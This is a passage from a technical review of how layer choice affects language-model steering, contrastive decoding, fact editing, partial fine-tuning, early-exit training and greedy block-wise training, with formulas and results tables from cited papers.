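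Testing steering at a single fixed layer is risky. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) shows that such a test can make steering look unreliable even when it works well at another layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tried to predict the best layer from how well each layer separates positive from negative examples. With vectors averaged over several tokens, steering at the three layers predicted to be best recovered a median of 100% of the best layer's improvement on open-ended questions. With vectors taken from the last token alone, the median was 90%, and in Qwen the predictions were badly wrong for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy.

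Steering in the middle layers also has drawbacks. Raj chose steering strengths meant to keep losses on three benchmarks within 3 percentage points, yet perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell by 10 points, although only 14 of the 56 individual falls were statistically clear. Raj chose the layers only for their effect on behaviour, so we can't tell from these results whether steering a later layer would have done less damage. Steering also affected behaviour less when the models wrote free text. Sycophancy still moved in both directions as intended, but hallucination increased whether Raj added or subtracted its vector.

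### Contrasting late layers with earlier ones

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the late layers without changing any hidden state. It decodes intermediate layers with the logit lens and favours tokens whose probability has risen by the last layer. The idea is that a plausible wrong answer may already be likely in earlier layers, while the correct one becomes likely later.

For each token, the method selects a layer M from a range of candidates. It takes the one whose distribution p_M differs most from the final distribution p_L, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

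JSD(p_L, p_M) = ½ KL(p_L ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_M ‖ m), where m = ½ (p_L + p_M)

It then scores each token v by

F(v) = ln(p_L(v) / p_M(v))

and applies a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The method excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, because a very unlikely token can have a large ratio by accident.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with "Seattle" and "Olympia" as candidates for the capital of Washington State. Suppose Seattle's probability rises from 0.45 at layer M to 0.50 at the final layer, while Olympia's rises from 0.05 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding picks Seattle. The ratio of final probability to layer M probability is 1.1 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia, so if these are the only candidates, the method gives Olympia a probability of 0.88.

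On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the highest range of candidate layers for contrast always performed best in validation. This range was the second half of the 32-layer LLaMA-7B and the top quarter of the 80-layer LLaMA-65B. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) later found, in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, that the method mostly selected the lowest layers in its range in LLaMA-7B. So on TruthfulQA, it was largely contrasting the end of that model with its middle.

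Later evaluations disagree about how well the method works. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. The table shows the percentage of probability the models assigned to true answers when several options could be true.

| Model | Evaluation | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Chuang and colleagues | 40.6 | 63.8 |
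| LLaMA-7B | Da Silva and colleagues | 41 | 52 |
| LLaMA-7B | Sakai and colleagues | 40.4 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Da Silva and colleagues | 48 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | Sakai and colleagues | 48.0 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | Da Silva and colleagues | 63 | 46 |

Da Silva and colleagues found clear gains on TruthfulQA only for the original LLaMA and Pythia. They also found that the original evaluation added up the scores F over an answer's tokens without applying the softmax. These scores are not log-probabilities and can be positive, so an answer with ten tokens scoring +0.2 each would beat one with five such tokens merely because it is longer. Applying the softmax removed about half of LLaMA-7B's gain on this measure.

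Sakai and colleagues report gains on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, but they follow the original evaluation protocol. If their evaluation also lacks the softmax, that could explain much of the disagreement over Mistral. They also chose layer M from attention patterns, which raised LLaMA-7B's score to 62.8 but improved on DoLa by only 0.1 points for Mistral.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest why the method fails on many models. In their logit lens plots, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low until a certain layer, then rise together. Comparing the last layer with one before the rise therefore does little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. So late layers may contribute most of the answer's logit without making a correct answer more likely than a wrong one.

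### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

If researchers knew which layer stores a fact, that layer would seem the natural one to edit. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing in 2022 to find it. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies a state h from the normal run into the noisy run, at one position and usually a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns:

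tracing effect = p(answer | noisy subject, h restored) − p(answer | noisy subject)

On average, the effects were largest in feed-forward layers in the early to middle part of the stack, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore edited facts there with a method called ROME, which slightly changes the second matrix of one feed-forward sublayer so that the subject's hidden state produces a new output, while the outputs for most other inputs barely change.

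ROME worked well, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing a particular fact did not help to predict where to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and tried each edit at nine different layers. Their main measure was how far an edit raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the possible increase:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

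At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Most of the first figure must come from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, so it is not strong evidence that the exact layer matters. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except layer 28, the last. The failure there is consistent with the limit on late changes. ROME edits the output at the subject's position, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry the change to the position where the model predicts the answer.

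Scores this close to the maximum also vary little, which leaves little variance for tracing results to explain. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this by testing four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. On average, the choice of layer to edit explained 58.5% of the variance in scores, and adding tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer from a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles the tracing procedure.

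Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact, and that tracing finds the ones that happen to store it. An edit to another layer could then override what those layers contribute. They consider this surprising, because earlier work had found that reordering layers badly damages a model. But when Lad and colleagues later swapped neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia, swaps in the middle of the stack did little harm, which makes the proposal more plausible.

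In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is which components tracing finds. Because tracing measures effects on the output, it may favour components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer over those that look the fact up. To find the layers that look up athletes' sports, they trained probes on each layer and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

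Besides using the original editing prompt, they asked for the edited facts in multiple-choice form and retrained the models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers held up better than edits guided by output tracing, which often did no better than updating the whole model. This is also evidence against leaving earlier computation intact when the aim is to remove knowledge. If an edit changes only how the model extracts a fact, another question format may still bring out the old answer.

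Later work supports using one layer to edit many facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compares the best single layer for each dataset with the best layer for each fact, using a variant of ROME on three models and five datasets. The single layer was usually almost as good. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the single layer reached an accuracy of 0.83 in GPT-2 XL, against 0.89 for the best layer per fact. The layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 0.69. The comparison somewhat favours the single layer, because the researchers chose it using the test data.

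*HiEdit* (2026) instead trained a system to choose layers for each fact in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. In an analysis of only 32 facts, it tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases. The system beat random layer choice, which is a weaker baseline than the best single layer. The best layers also differ between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried every block of four neighbouring layers in four models, after finding that the defaults from earlier work did not transfer reliably.

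### Fine-tuning only some layers

Editing a fact usually changes a small part of a model, whereas fine-tuning can teach it a broader skill. In *LLaMAX2*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve the translations of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer chat model, without harming its reasoning. Fine-tuning all the layers made translation worse in most languages. When they trained one layer at a time, training a middle layer could sharply reduce translation quality, and layer 20 gave the worst result.

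They attribute this to the general-purpose representations in the middle layers. Gradients for the attention weights were also largest around layer 20, so a learning rate that suits other layers may have been too high there. The result shows that training this layer alone did damage under one set-up, not that the layer should never be trained.

Gao and colleagues next trained groups of layers at the bottom and top of the stack. The table averages the scores for translation into and out of English because the paper appears to swap those two columns in its bottom-layer results. Scores are in spBLEU, which compares a translation's wording with a reference translation, and higher is better.

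| Layers trained | Average spBLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Bottom 4 | 33.1 |
| Bottom 8 | 27.8 |
| Bottom 15 | 22.9 |
| Top 4 | 29.9 |
| Top 8 | 31.6 |
| Top 15 | 32.7 |
| Bottom 4, then top 4 | 34.3 |
| Bottom 4, then top 15 | 35.4 |

Training only the top four layers left the model worse at translation than before. Training the top fifteen helped slightly, but that group covers over 40% of the stack and reaches well below the late layers. Training the bottom four first and then the top four worked better than training either group alone. Training the bottom four and top fifteen gave the largest gain, with layer 20 and the other middle layers frozen.

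These results are hard to reconcile with a simple preference for late layers, but they don't establish a general rule for the bottom of the stack either. Training eight of the bottom layers instead of four turned a gain into a loss. For code generation, the choice of data mattered more than the choice of layers. Training the selected layers on one dataset cut the LiveCodeBench-V5 score from 55.7 to 25.2, almost as far as full fine-tuning did (24.0). Training them on another dataset raised it to 56.9, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 53.3.

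## Training intermediate layers to predict the next token

Steering, editing and fine-tuning all start from a model that has learned to predict the next token from its last layer. Engineers can also train the intermediate layers to predict it, a practice known as deep supervision. This makes a usable prediction form in earlier layers, and the final layer's scores measure how much this worsens the model's final predictions.

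### One loss for each layer

Each chosen layer k gets a prediction head, which turns h_k into next-token probabilities, and its own cross-entropy loss CE_k. The general formula, as *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) gives it, is a weighted sum:

L_total = Σ_k α_k · CE_k, where Σ_k α_k = 1

Ordinary training puts all the weight on the last layer. Because a loss at layer k trains layers 1 to k, the gradient for the weights of layer j combines the losses from j upwards:

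∂L_total/∂θ_j = Σ_(k ≥ j) α_k · ∂CE_k/∂θ_j

If each layer of a 32-layer model has its own next-token loss and all the losses have equal weight, layer 1 receives gradients from all 32 losses, while layer 32 receives a gradient only from its own, which carries about 3% of the total weight. Early layers have to help nearby heads predict the next token and also prepare information that much later layers will need, and these two goals can conflict.

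Each layer can have its own prediction head, or all layers can share the model's unembedding. With a shared unembedding, training directly optimizes the predictions that the logit lens reads from each layer. Either way, decoding every layer takes a lot of compute. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding has 38.6 million weights, compared with about 7 million in a whole layer.

Deep supervision has two purposes. The first is to make optimisation easier, because a loss at an intermediate layer gives the layers below it a gradient that has passed through fewer layers. If this is the only purpose, the trained model uses only the last layer's prediction, so engineers can phase out the other losses and discard their heads. The second purpose is early exit, which saves computation by taking the prediction from an intermediate layer. The trained model then needs good intermediate predictions, so the losses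 usually stay on until training ends.

### A training aid for deep models

Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, used intermediate losses to make a 64-layer transformer trainable. The model predicted each character from the previous 512. In their earlier attempts, models deeper than ten layers had converged slowly and predicted poorly.

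Every layer had its own classifier, and the lower layers' losses received less weight as training went on. In a model with L layers, the loss at intermediate layer k stopped after a fraction k/(2L) of training. With 64 layers, the loss at layer 16 stopped after an eighth of training and the loss at layer 32 after a quarter. Only the final layer's loss remained after the halfway point.

The researchers measured quality in bits per character, the average of −log₂ p(correct character), where lower is better. On the development set of text8, a Wikipedia dataset, the full model scored 1.062, while the same model trained without intermediate-layer losses scored 1.158.

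That is a large difference for this dataset. On the test set, the 64-layer model scored 1.13 and a 12-layer model scored 1.18. If removing the losses hurt test scores as much as development scores, the 64-layer model would have scored about 1.23 without them, worse than the 12-layer model. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because Al-Rfou and colleagues reused settings they had chosen for the model with the losses.

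This purpose matters less now, since models such as the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B train without intermediate losses. This may be partly because pre-norm models largely avoid the shrinking gradients of post-norm models.

### LayerSkip

Deep supervision is still used to train models for early exit. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) first decoded every layer of Llama 1 7B on one coding prompt. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers to reach its final prediction, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. They wanted to train models to reach their final predictions in earlier layers.

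Their recipe adds next-token losses through the shared unembedding, with weights that grow with depth. Numbering layers from 1, the unnormalised weights are

e_k = s · k(k − 1)/2 for k < L

e_L = (L − 1) + s · (L − 1)(L − 2)/2

Here s, between 0 and 1, sets how much the intermediate layers count. Dividing each layer's weight by the sum of the weights for all active losses gives α_k. For Llama 2 7B (s = 0.2, 32 layers) with every loss active, the last layer has 11% of the weight, layer 31 has 8%, layer 16 has 2% and layer 1 has none. Elhoushi and colleagues favour later layers because predicting from them is easier.

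Even with these weights, applying every loss at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. The recipe therefore rotates the losses. For Llama 2 7B, each layer's exit loss was active in one step out of eight. An alternative schedule switches the losses on one at a time, from the last layer down, so the number of active losses grows during training, whereas it fell for the 64-layer character model. The recipe also skips layers at random during training, with a probability that rises from zero at the first layer to 10–20% at the last. This makes the model less dependent on its late layers.

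Exiting early still produced poor text. When Llama 2 7B wrote news summaries from layer 8, its ROUGE-2 score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, was 0.012, compared with 0.079 for the full model without LayerSkip. Elhoushi and colleagues solved this by using the early layers only to draft several tokens, which the remaining layers then check together. The model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the full model's prediction, and replaces that token with the prediction. Checking several tokens at once is faster than generating them one by one, and the check can reuse the early layers' computations.

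With this method, the summaries scored 0.078 and generation was 1.86 times as fast. Speedups ranged from 1.34 to 2.16 times across models and tasks. An intermediate layer can be used to draft tokens if it often agrees with the last layer, even if it doesn't predict well by itself. The full model accepted 69% of the tokens drafted at layer 8.

### The cost at the last layer

Checking the drafts restores the quality of the full LayerSkip-trained model, which may differ from the quality of the original model. The table compares released Llama models with the same models after further pretraining with LayerSkip. "Middle" means the layer halfway up the model.

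| Model and measure | Last layer, original | Last layer, LayerSkip | Middle, original | Middle, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 13B, Wikipedia perplexity | 3.97 | 3.98 | 507 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia perplexity | 5.63 | 5.38 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU accuracy | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU accuracy | 55.2% | 53.7% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
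| Llama 3 8B, MMLU accuracy | 66.5% | 60.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |

The middle layers' perplexity improved greatly, but they still recalled few facts. On NaturalQuestions, which needs open-ended answers, the score of Llama 2 7B's middle layer rose from almost 0% to 4%, while the original model's last layer scored 25%. Multiple-choice scores fell much less at the middle layer, as they did when Gromov and colleagues pruned deep layers.

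At the last layer, perplexity improved or barely changed, while MMLU accuracy fell. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 54.2% to 45.0%. We can't attribute all of this to the exit losses, because the LayerSkip models had trained on 52 billion more tokens than the originals (419 billion more for Llama 3 8B). A different mix of training text could also have shifted the scores.

Two other experiments avoid this problem. Elhoushi and colleagues pretrained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, with and without LayerSkip, on the same 26 billion tokens. With LayerSkip, the last layer did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others, but after so little training, scores on several benchmarks were near chance. They also fine-tuned a 24-layer model both ways to translate requests into a formal structure. With LayerSkip, 79.4% of the answers from layer 12 were exactly right,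 while the ordinary model got none right with layers removed. LayerSkip lowered accuracy at the last layer from 85.9% to 82.9%.

Llama 3's larger losses may be related to how long it had already trained. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, more pretraining lowered perplexity at layer 24, the last layer, but sharply raised it at layer 12. The exit loss prevented that rise. Ordinary training thus seems to move middle-layer states away from the form the unembedding can decode, so a model that has trained for longer would need a larger change to reverse this. These perplexities measure only how well the logit lens can decode the middle layers, which may have held just as much information as before.

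### Early exit since LayerSkip

Newer models seem less suited to early exit without special training. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how many layers each model could skip while losing no more than about 5 points of accuracy, on 100 prompts per dataset. They gave the exit rule the final logits in advance, so it could compare them with an intermediate layer's logits. Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on MMLU and 2.1% on GSM8K. Llama 3 8B could skip less than 0.2% on either.

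The trend has exceptions. GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, could skip 7.3% and 4.5%. Wei and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds, but their rule requires similar logits across the whole vocabulary. A model that always outputs its top token only needs the right token to rank first, which can happen much earlier, as it did when Llama 1 7B completed the coding prompt.

One alternative is to train an extra module that predicts the final hidden state from hidden states at different depths. *ADEPT* (2026) does this for GPT2 XL and Llama 7B.

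Looped models show the trade-off in a simple form. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) trained small four-loop models with the next-token loss applied either after every loop or only after the last one. It reports perplexities averaged over three seeds.

| Parameters | Loss applied | Exit after loop 1 | Exit after loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | After loop 4 only | 1.1 billion | 5.04 |
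| 44 million | After every loop | 5.58 | 5.59 |
| 129 million | After loop 4 only | 250 | 4.66 |
| 129 million | After every loop | 4.98 | 4.97 |

Applying the loss after every loop made the first exit usable, but it raised the final perplexity by 7–11%, and the last three loops then brought almost no improvement. The increase depended on how the hidden states were decoded. When the researchers decoded the smaller model's states without normalising them, applying the loss after every loop gave a perplexity of 5.14 at the first exit and 4.94 at the last, about the same as applying it only after the last loop (4.97). With normalisation, the loss doesn't depend on the length of the hidden state, and *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* treats this as a gap in the supervision. Results from looped models may also overstate the conflict between exits, because every loop uses the same weights and can't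 specialise as the layers of an ordinary model can.

For early exit to work, the loss also has to score each exit separately. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) compared this with a single loss on a weighted mixture of the hidden states from all iterations. When the model's closing layers were then given only the last iteration's state, the mixture-trained model got worse by about 0.2 bits per byte, because it had learned to predict from the mixture and not from any single iteration. The model whose loss had scored every iteration did not get worse.

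### Training several late layers as an ensemble

Training a mixture makes sense if the model also uses the mixture to generate text. *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble* (Luo and Specia, 2024) applied this idea to the last few layers of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which each have 32 layers.

They first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B with the loss on one late layer at a time. The loss started higher than at the last layer but converged to a similar level. An added loss term that pulled the layer's prediction towards the last layer's prediction helped with this. The layers solved partly different sets of problems, which suggested that combining them might help.

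Their method, MoDE, adds up the logits z_k of the last three layers:

logits = Σ_k g_k · z_k

A small router network computes the weights g_k from the hidden state that enters those layers. Each layer gets its own trainable normalisation before the shared unembedding. The total loss is the next-token loss on the mixture plus a term that scores the earlier layers separately:

L_MoDE = CE(mixture) + λ · Σ_k KL(p_k ‖ p_L)

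The researchers added MoDE to existing methods that fine-tune few parameters, including LoRA, which learns low-rank changes to the weight matrices. On seven sets of maths problems, MoDE raised LoRA's average accuracy from 54.5% to 54.8% in LLaMA2-7B and from 77.2% to 77.6% in LLaMA3-8B. Gains this small could come from chance differences between training runs.

When the researchers left LoRA out of the last three layers, adding MoDE raised the averages from 53.0% to about 54.0% and from 76.4% to 76.9%. Both were within half a point of the averages with LoRA in every layer, and MoDE increased the number of trainable parameters by 0.04%.

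Using three or four layers worked best overall. Extending the ensemble to six layers helped on easy science questions but hurt accuracy on GSM8K. Removing the KL term hurt performance more than removing the extra normalisation did, although λ was only 0.0001. Using only the highest-weighted layers made generation up to 1.6 times as fast, with slightly lower accuracy.

These results fit the view that a few layers near the top are already close to producing an answer. They are weak evidence for placing an auxiliary loss there, because MoDE changes the output as well as the training. Averaging several predictions often helps by itself, so some of the gain may come from averaging rather than from training the late layers differently.

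### Forcing every layer towards the final prediction

LayerSkip and MoDE report the effect on accuracy. Oskin added penalties at every layer of the 12-layer, 125-million-parameter model described earlier, trained it from scratch, and also measured the effects inside the model.

The first penalty compares each layer's logit-lens distribution p_k with the final one:

L_KL = (α/L) · Σ_k KL(p_L ‖ p_k)

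This is the same divergence used to train a tuned lens, but here it trains the model instead of the lens. A stop-gradient holds p_L fixed, so the penalty acts like a next-token loss at every layer, with the model's final prediction as the target instead of the true token.

Oskin raised α from 0.1 to 10. In the middle of the stack, the angle between a layer's decoded logits and the final logits fell from 75° without the penalty to 45°, 24°, 18° and then 15°, before levelling off near 13°. No setting improved on ordinary training, and over the same range LAMBADA accuracy fell from 27.1% to 14.2% and perplexity rose from 19 to 28.

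At an early layer, the model has done less of the computation that brings in context, so the layer often can't produce the final distribution. At α = 10, the penalties on the first eleven layers have about nine times the total weight of the next-token loss, so training reduces final accuracy to improve intermediate predictions that nobody will use.

The second penalty ignores how confident a layer's prediction is and looks only at its direction. With the logits of each layer centred by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary, and φ_k the angle between layer k's logits and the final ones, it is

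L_angle = (α/L) · Σ_k (cos φ_k − 1)²

averaged over token positions. This brought the middle of the stack to about the same 13° with far less damage. At α = 3, the usable models averaged 25.8% on LAMBADA with a perplexity of 19.5, while the KL penalty at the same coefficient gave 19.1% and 22.0.

The angle term and the KL penalty have equal coefficients, but they don't affect training equally. The angle term is about 0.55 at 75° but only 0.0007 at 13°, so it almost vanishes once the angle is small. The KL penalty stays above zero until the probabilities match too.

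| | Ordinary training | Angle penalty, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs | 5 of 9 | 6 of 15 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 26.6% | 25.8% |
| BLiMP accuracy | 80.5% | about 80% |
| Perplexity | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| Participation ratio, first seven layers | about 25 | 14 |
| Feed-forward contribution to the answer's logit | +255 | +9,103 |
| Attention contribution to the answer's logit | close to 0 | −8,113 |

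BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The participation ratio measures how many directions a set of hidden states effectively uses. If λ_i is the variance of the states along their i-th principal direction, then

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. Two directions with variances 9 and 1 give only 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. Under the angle penalty, the ratio over the first seven layers averaged 14, and individual runs ranged from 9 to 21.

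The contributions changed even more. Feed-forward layers contributed about 36 times as much towards the answer as in ordinary models, and attention cancelled most of it. The sizes varied between the six runs, but attention's contribution was negative in all of them. If these totals are in ordinary logit units, much of the remaining +990 must be common to many tokens, because a lead of even 20 logits over every other token would make the model almost certain of the answer.

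Oskin explains the pattern with the blurring argument from the rotation experiment, saying that attention writes against the answer to cancel the blur. Alternatively, early layers may have to produce a guess before they have enough context, and attention may remove that guess when it brings in new information. The angle penalty would allow either, since it constrains the direction of the running sum but not the size of the individual writes.

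### What similar scores can hide

The angle-penalty models from successful runs have almost normal average perplexity, LAMBADA and BLiMP scores. These averages exclude the nine runs that failed. Seven did not finish training, and two finished without producing a usable model. Ordinary training also failed in four of nine runs, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the penalty made failure more likely.

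Leaving out failed runs also narrows the range of scores that can enter the average. Oskin excluded one ordinary run with a perplexity of about 21.6. If similar standards decided which angle-penalty runs counted as usable, the selection accounts for part of their closeness to ordinary models.

The three tests also cover only a few abilities. They all score the probabilities a model gives to text it didn't write, and none requires a long answer or further training. Hidden states that span fewer directions could be enough for these tests but inadequate for a task that uses the missing directions. This may have happened at larger scale in LayerSkip, where Llama 3 8B's perplexity on Wikipedia improved but its accuracy on GSM8K fell by nine points.

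However, the lost dimensions may never have mattered. In other experiments with the same architecture, Oskin produced groups of models whose participation ratios averaged 30 and 54 but whose benchmark scores were about the same, and concluded that the ratio doesn't measure capability. The large opposing contributions are a more specific concern, because an answer that is the small difference between two huge totals could be sensitive to small errors, such as those from storing weights at lower precision. Oskin did not test this.

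### From a 125-million-parameter model to LayerSkip

Oskin presents these penalties as the kind of pressure that early-exit training applies. The comparison is fair in that both methods make intermediate states readable through the model's own unembedding, but they weight the layers differently. With every exit loss active, LayerSkip's formula gives the first half of Llama 2 7B about 12% of the total loss weight, while the KL penalty at α = 10 gives the first half of its model about 49%.

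LayerSkip also trains each exit on the true next token, activates only some losses at each step in most of its experiments, and often starts from a pretrained model. The angle penalty is stricter than any next-token loss because its target is perfect alignment at every layer, including layers where the next token can't yet be determined. A layer can achieve a low next-token loss by spreading its probability over plausible tokens.

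Greater depth and width may also make the conflict milder, but Llama 3 8B's lower scores are a reason not to assume so. An exit at the middle of a 12-layer model leaves six layers to refine the answer, while one at the middle of a 32-layer model leaves sixteen. The larger model's hidden states also have 4,096 entries instead of 768, which leaves more room for an early guess alongside other information.

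The drop in LAMBADA accuracy to 14.2% is therefore a poor predictor of LayerSkip's results, since its own comparisons found much smaller drops. Oskin's results are more useful for suggesting what to measure. Researchers could measure both the participation ratio and the direct contributions by running a LayerSkip model and a matched model trained without the exit losses on sample text, with no further training. Neither study can show which layer's loss does the damage, because both attach losses throughout the stack. Finding out would require training a series of models, each with a loss of the same weight at a different single layer.

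## Training blocks separately and predicting more than one token ahead

In a deeply supervised model, each layer receives gradients from every loss above it, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a loss at one depth. Greedy local learning makes this easier by blocking the gradients from later losses, so each part of the stack learns from one nearby loss.

### Greedy local learning

The method divides the stack into K blocks of consecutive layers. Let B_i be the function that block i computes, H_i the hidden states it outputs, H_0 the embeddings, and sg a stop-gradient. Then

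H_1 = B_1(H_0)

H_i = B_i(sg[H_(i−1)]) for i ≥ 2

Each block except the last has an auxiliary head and a loss computed from H_i. The last block has the model's usual output and next-token loss. The forward pass is the same as in an ordinary model, but each loss trains only its own block and head (the first also trains the embeddings). With K = 1, this is ordinary training.

In a 12-layer model with four blocks, layers 1–3 are trained only on the loss from the head after layer 3. They get no gradient from layers 4–12, which would be their only source of gradient in ordinary training. The difference in final loss between the two methods therefore measures how much supervising those layers locally hurts the model. This is an extreme case, since an auxiliary loss normally adds to the gradient from later layers.

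Training blocks separately interests engineers because it saves memory and makes it easier to spread a model over machines with slow connections. In ordinary training, a layer must store its intermediate results until the gradient arrives from the top of the stack, whereas a separately trained block can update immediately.

### The cost of separate training

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, trained Llama-style models with 125 million parameters (12 layers) and 400 million parameters (24 layers). They trained on educational web text with 20 tokens per parameter, about 2.7 billion tokens for the smaller model and 7.5 billion for the larger. They compared two kinds of auxiliary head. The MLP head has one feed-forward sublayer and its own unembedding, and the transformer head adds a full transformer layer before those two parts.

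The losses here are next-token losses at the final output on held-out text, in nats (the unit of −ln p). Ordinary training reached 2.771 at 125 million parameters and 2.418 at 400 million. The table shows how much higher the loss was when the blocks were trained separately.

| Parameters | Blocks | MLP heads | Transformer heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | +0.046 | +0.028 |
| 125 million | 4 | +0.132 | +0.078 |
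| 400 million | 2 | +0.041 | +0.032 |
| 400 million | 4 | +0.112 | +0.075 |

A gap of 0.046 raises perplexity by about 5%, and a gap of 0.132 raises it by 14%. In every case, the gap more than doubled from two blocks to four. Shorter blocks can't fully explain this increase, because the smaller model with K = 2 and the larger model with K = 4 both have six-layer blocks, yet their gaps with MLP heads are 0.046 and 0.112.

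Moon and colleagues report that Laskin and colleagues found the same trend in 2021. In a 4-layer model with 6 million parameters, the loss was 3.62 with ordinary training, 3.73 when the model was split into two separately trained blocks, and 3.76 when every layer was trained separately. When neighbouring blocks shared a layer and its two updates were averaged, the loss was 3.66, so even a little overlap seems to help.

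Transformer heads closed 22–41% of the gap left by MLP heads. They are larger and use more compute, but their attention may also matter. An MLP head processes each position separately, so block 1's output at one position affects only the prediction made there. The loss therefore doesn't train the block to include information in that output that later positions will need. A transformer head lets later positions attend to the output, so their losses can train the block to include that information. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the head's size.

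### Representation myopia

Moon and colleagues also tracked the loss at each block. In the 125-million-parameter model with four blocks, the four curves nearly coincided. The first block, with three layers and a head, nearly matched the loss of the whole locally trained stack. The pattern was similar at 400 million parameters. Transformer heads lowered all the curves, but they stayed close together.

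The researchers call this "representation myopia", meaning that each block learns to predict the next token itself and does little to prepare features for the block after it. They acknowledge that the curves don't directly show that the first block has discarded anything useful.

Later blocks contributed more in a larger experiment. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer models with 340 million to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, averaging their main results over three seeds. Their heads have two transformer layers each and predict through a read-only copy of the model's final unembedding, which only the final loss updates. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with four blocks, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 28.2 after the first block to 24.8 after the second, but the last two blocks lowered it only to 24.2 and then 23.6. Ordinary training reached 21.6.

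The method works partly because the blocks share an unembedding. At 1.3 billion parameters with two blocks, perplexity was 22.3 with a shared unembedding and 22.7 when each head learned its own. With four blocks sharing an unembedding, the perplexity gap to ordinary training fell from 11.2% at 340 million parameters to 6.1% at 2 billion.

Yin and colleagues also measured how well each block's local gradient agreed with the gradient of the final loss, using the cosine between the two. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. These figures come from single runs of an 8-layer, 40-million-parameter model with four blocks.

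| Unembedding | Transformer layers in each head | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Shared | 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Separate | 0 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The gradients of later losses agreed better with the final loss's gradient when the two-layer heads shared an unembedding, but less well when the unembeddings were separate. Whether a later attachment layer is better can therefore depend on the head. Gradient agreement also doesn't fully predict perplexity, since two of the paper's methods had similar cosines but different perplexities.

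*DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) trains each block to remove noise instead of using local next-token losses, and reports that this matches ordinary training. Moon and colleagues point out that the evaluation scored the quality of generated text rather than the likelihood of real text, so the result can't be compared with their own loss gaps.

### Multi-token prediction

A next-token loss gives an early block little reason to keep information that will be useful only later. Multi-token prediction changes the target by asking the model, at each position t, for the next n tokens:

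L = −Σ_t Σ_i ln p_i(x_(t+i) | x_1, …, x_t), with i from 1 to n

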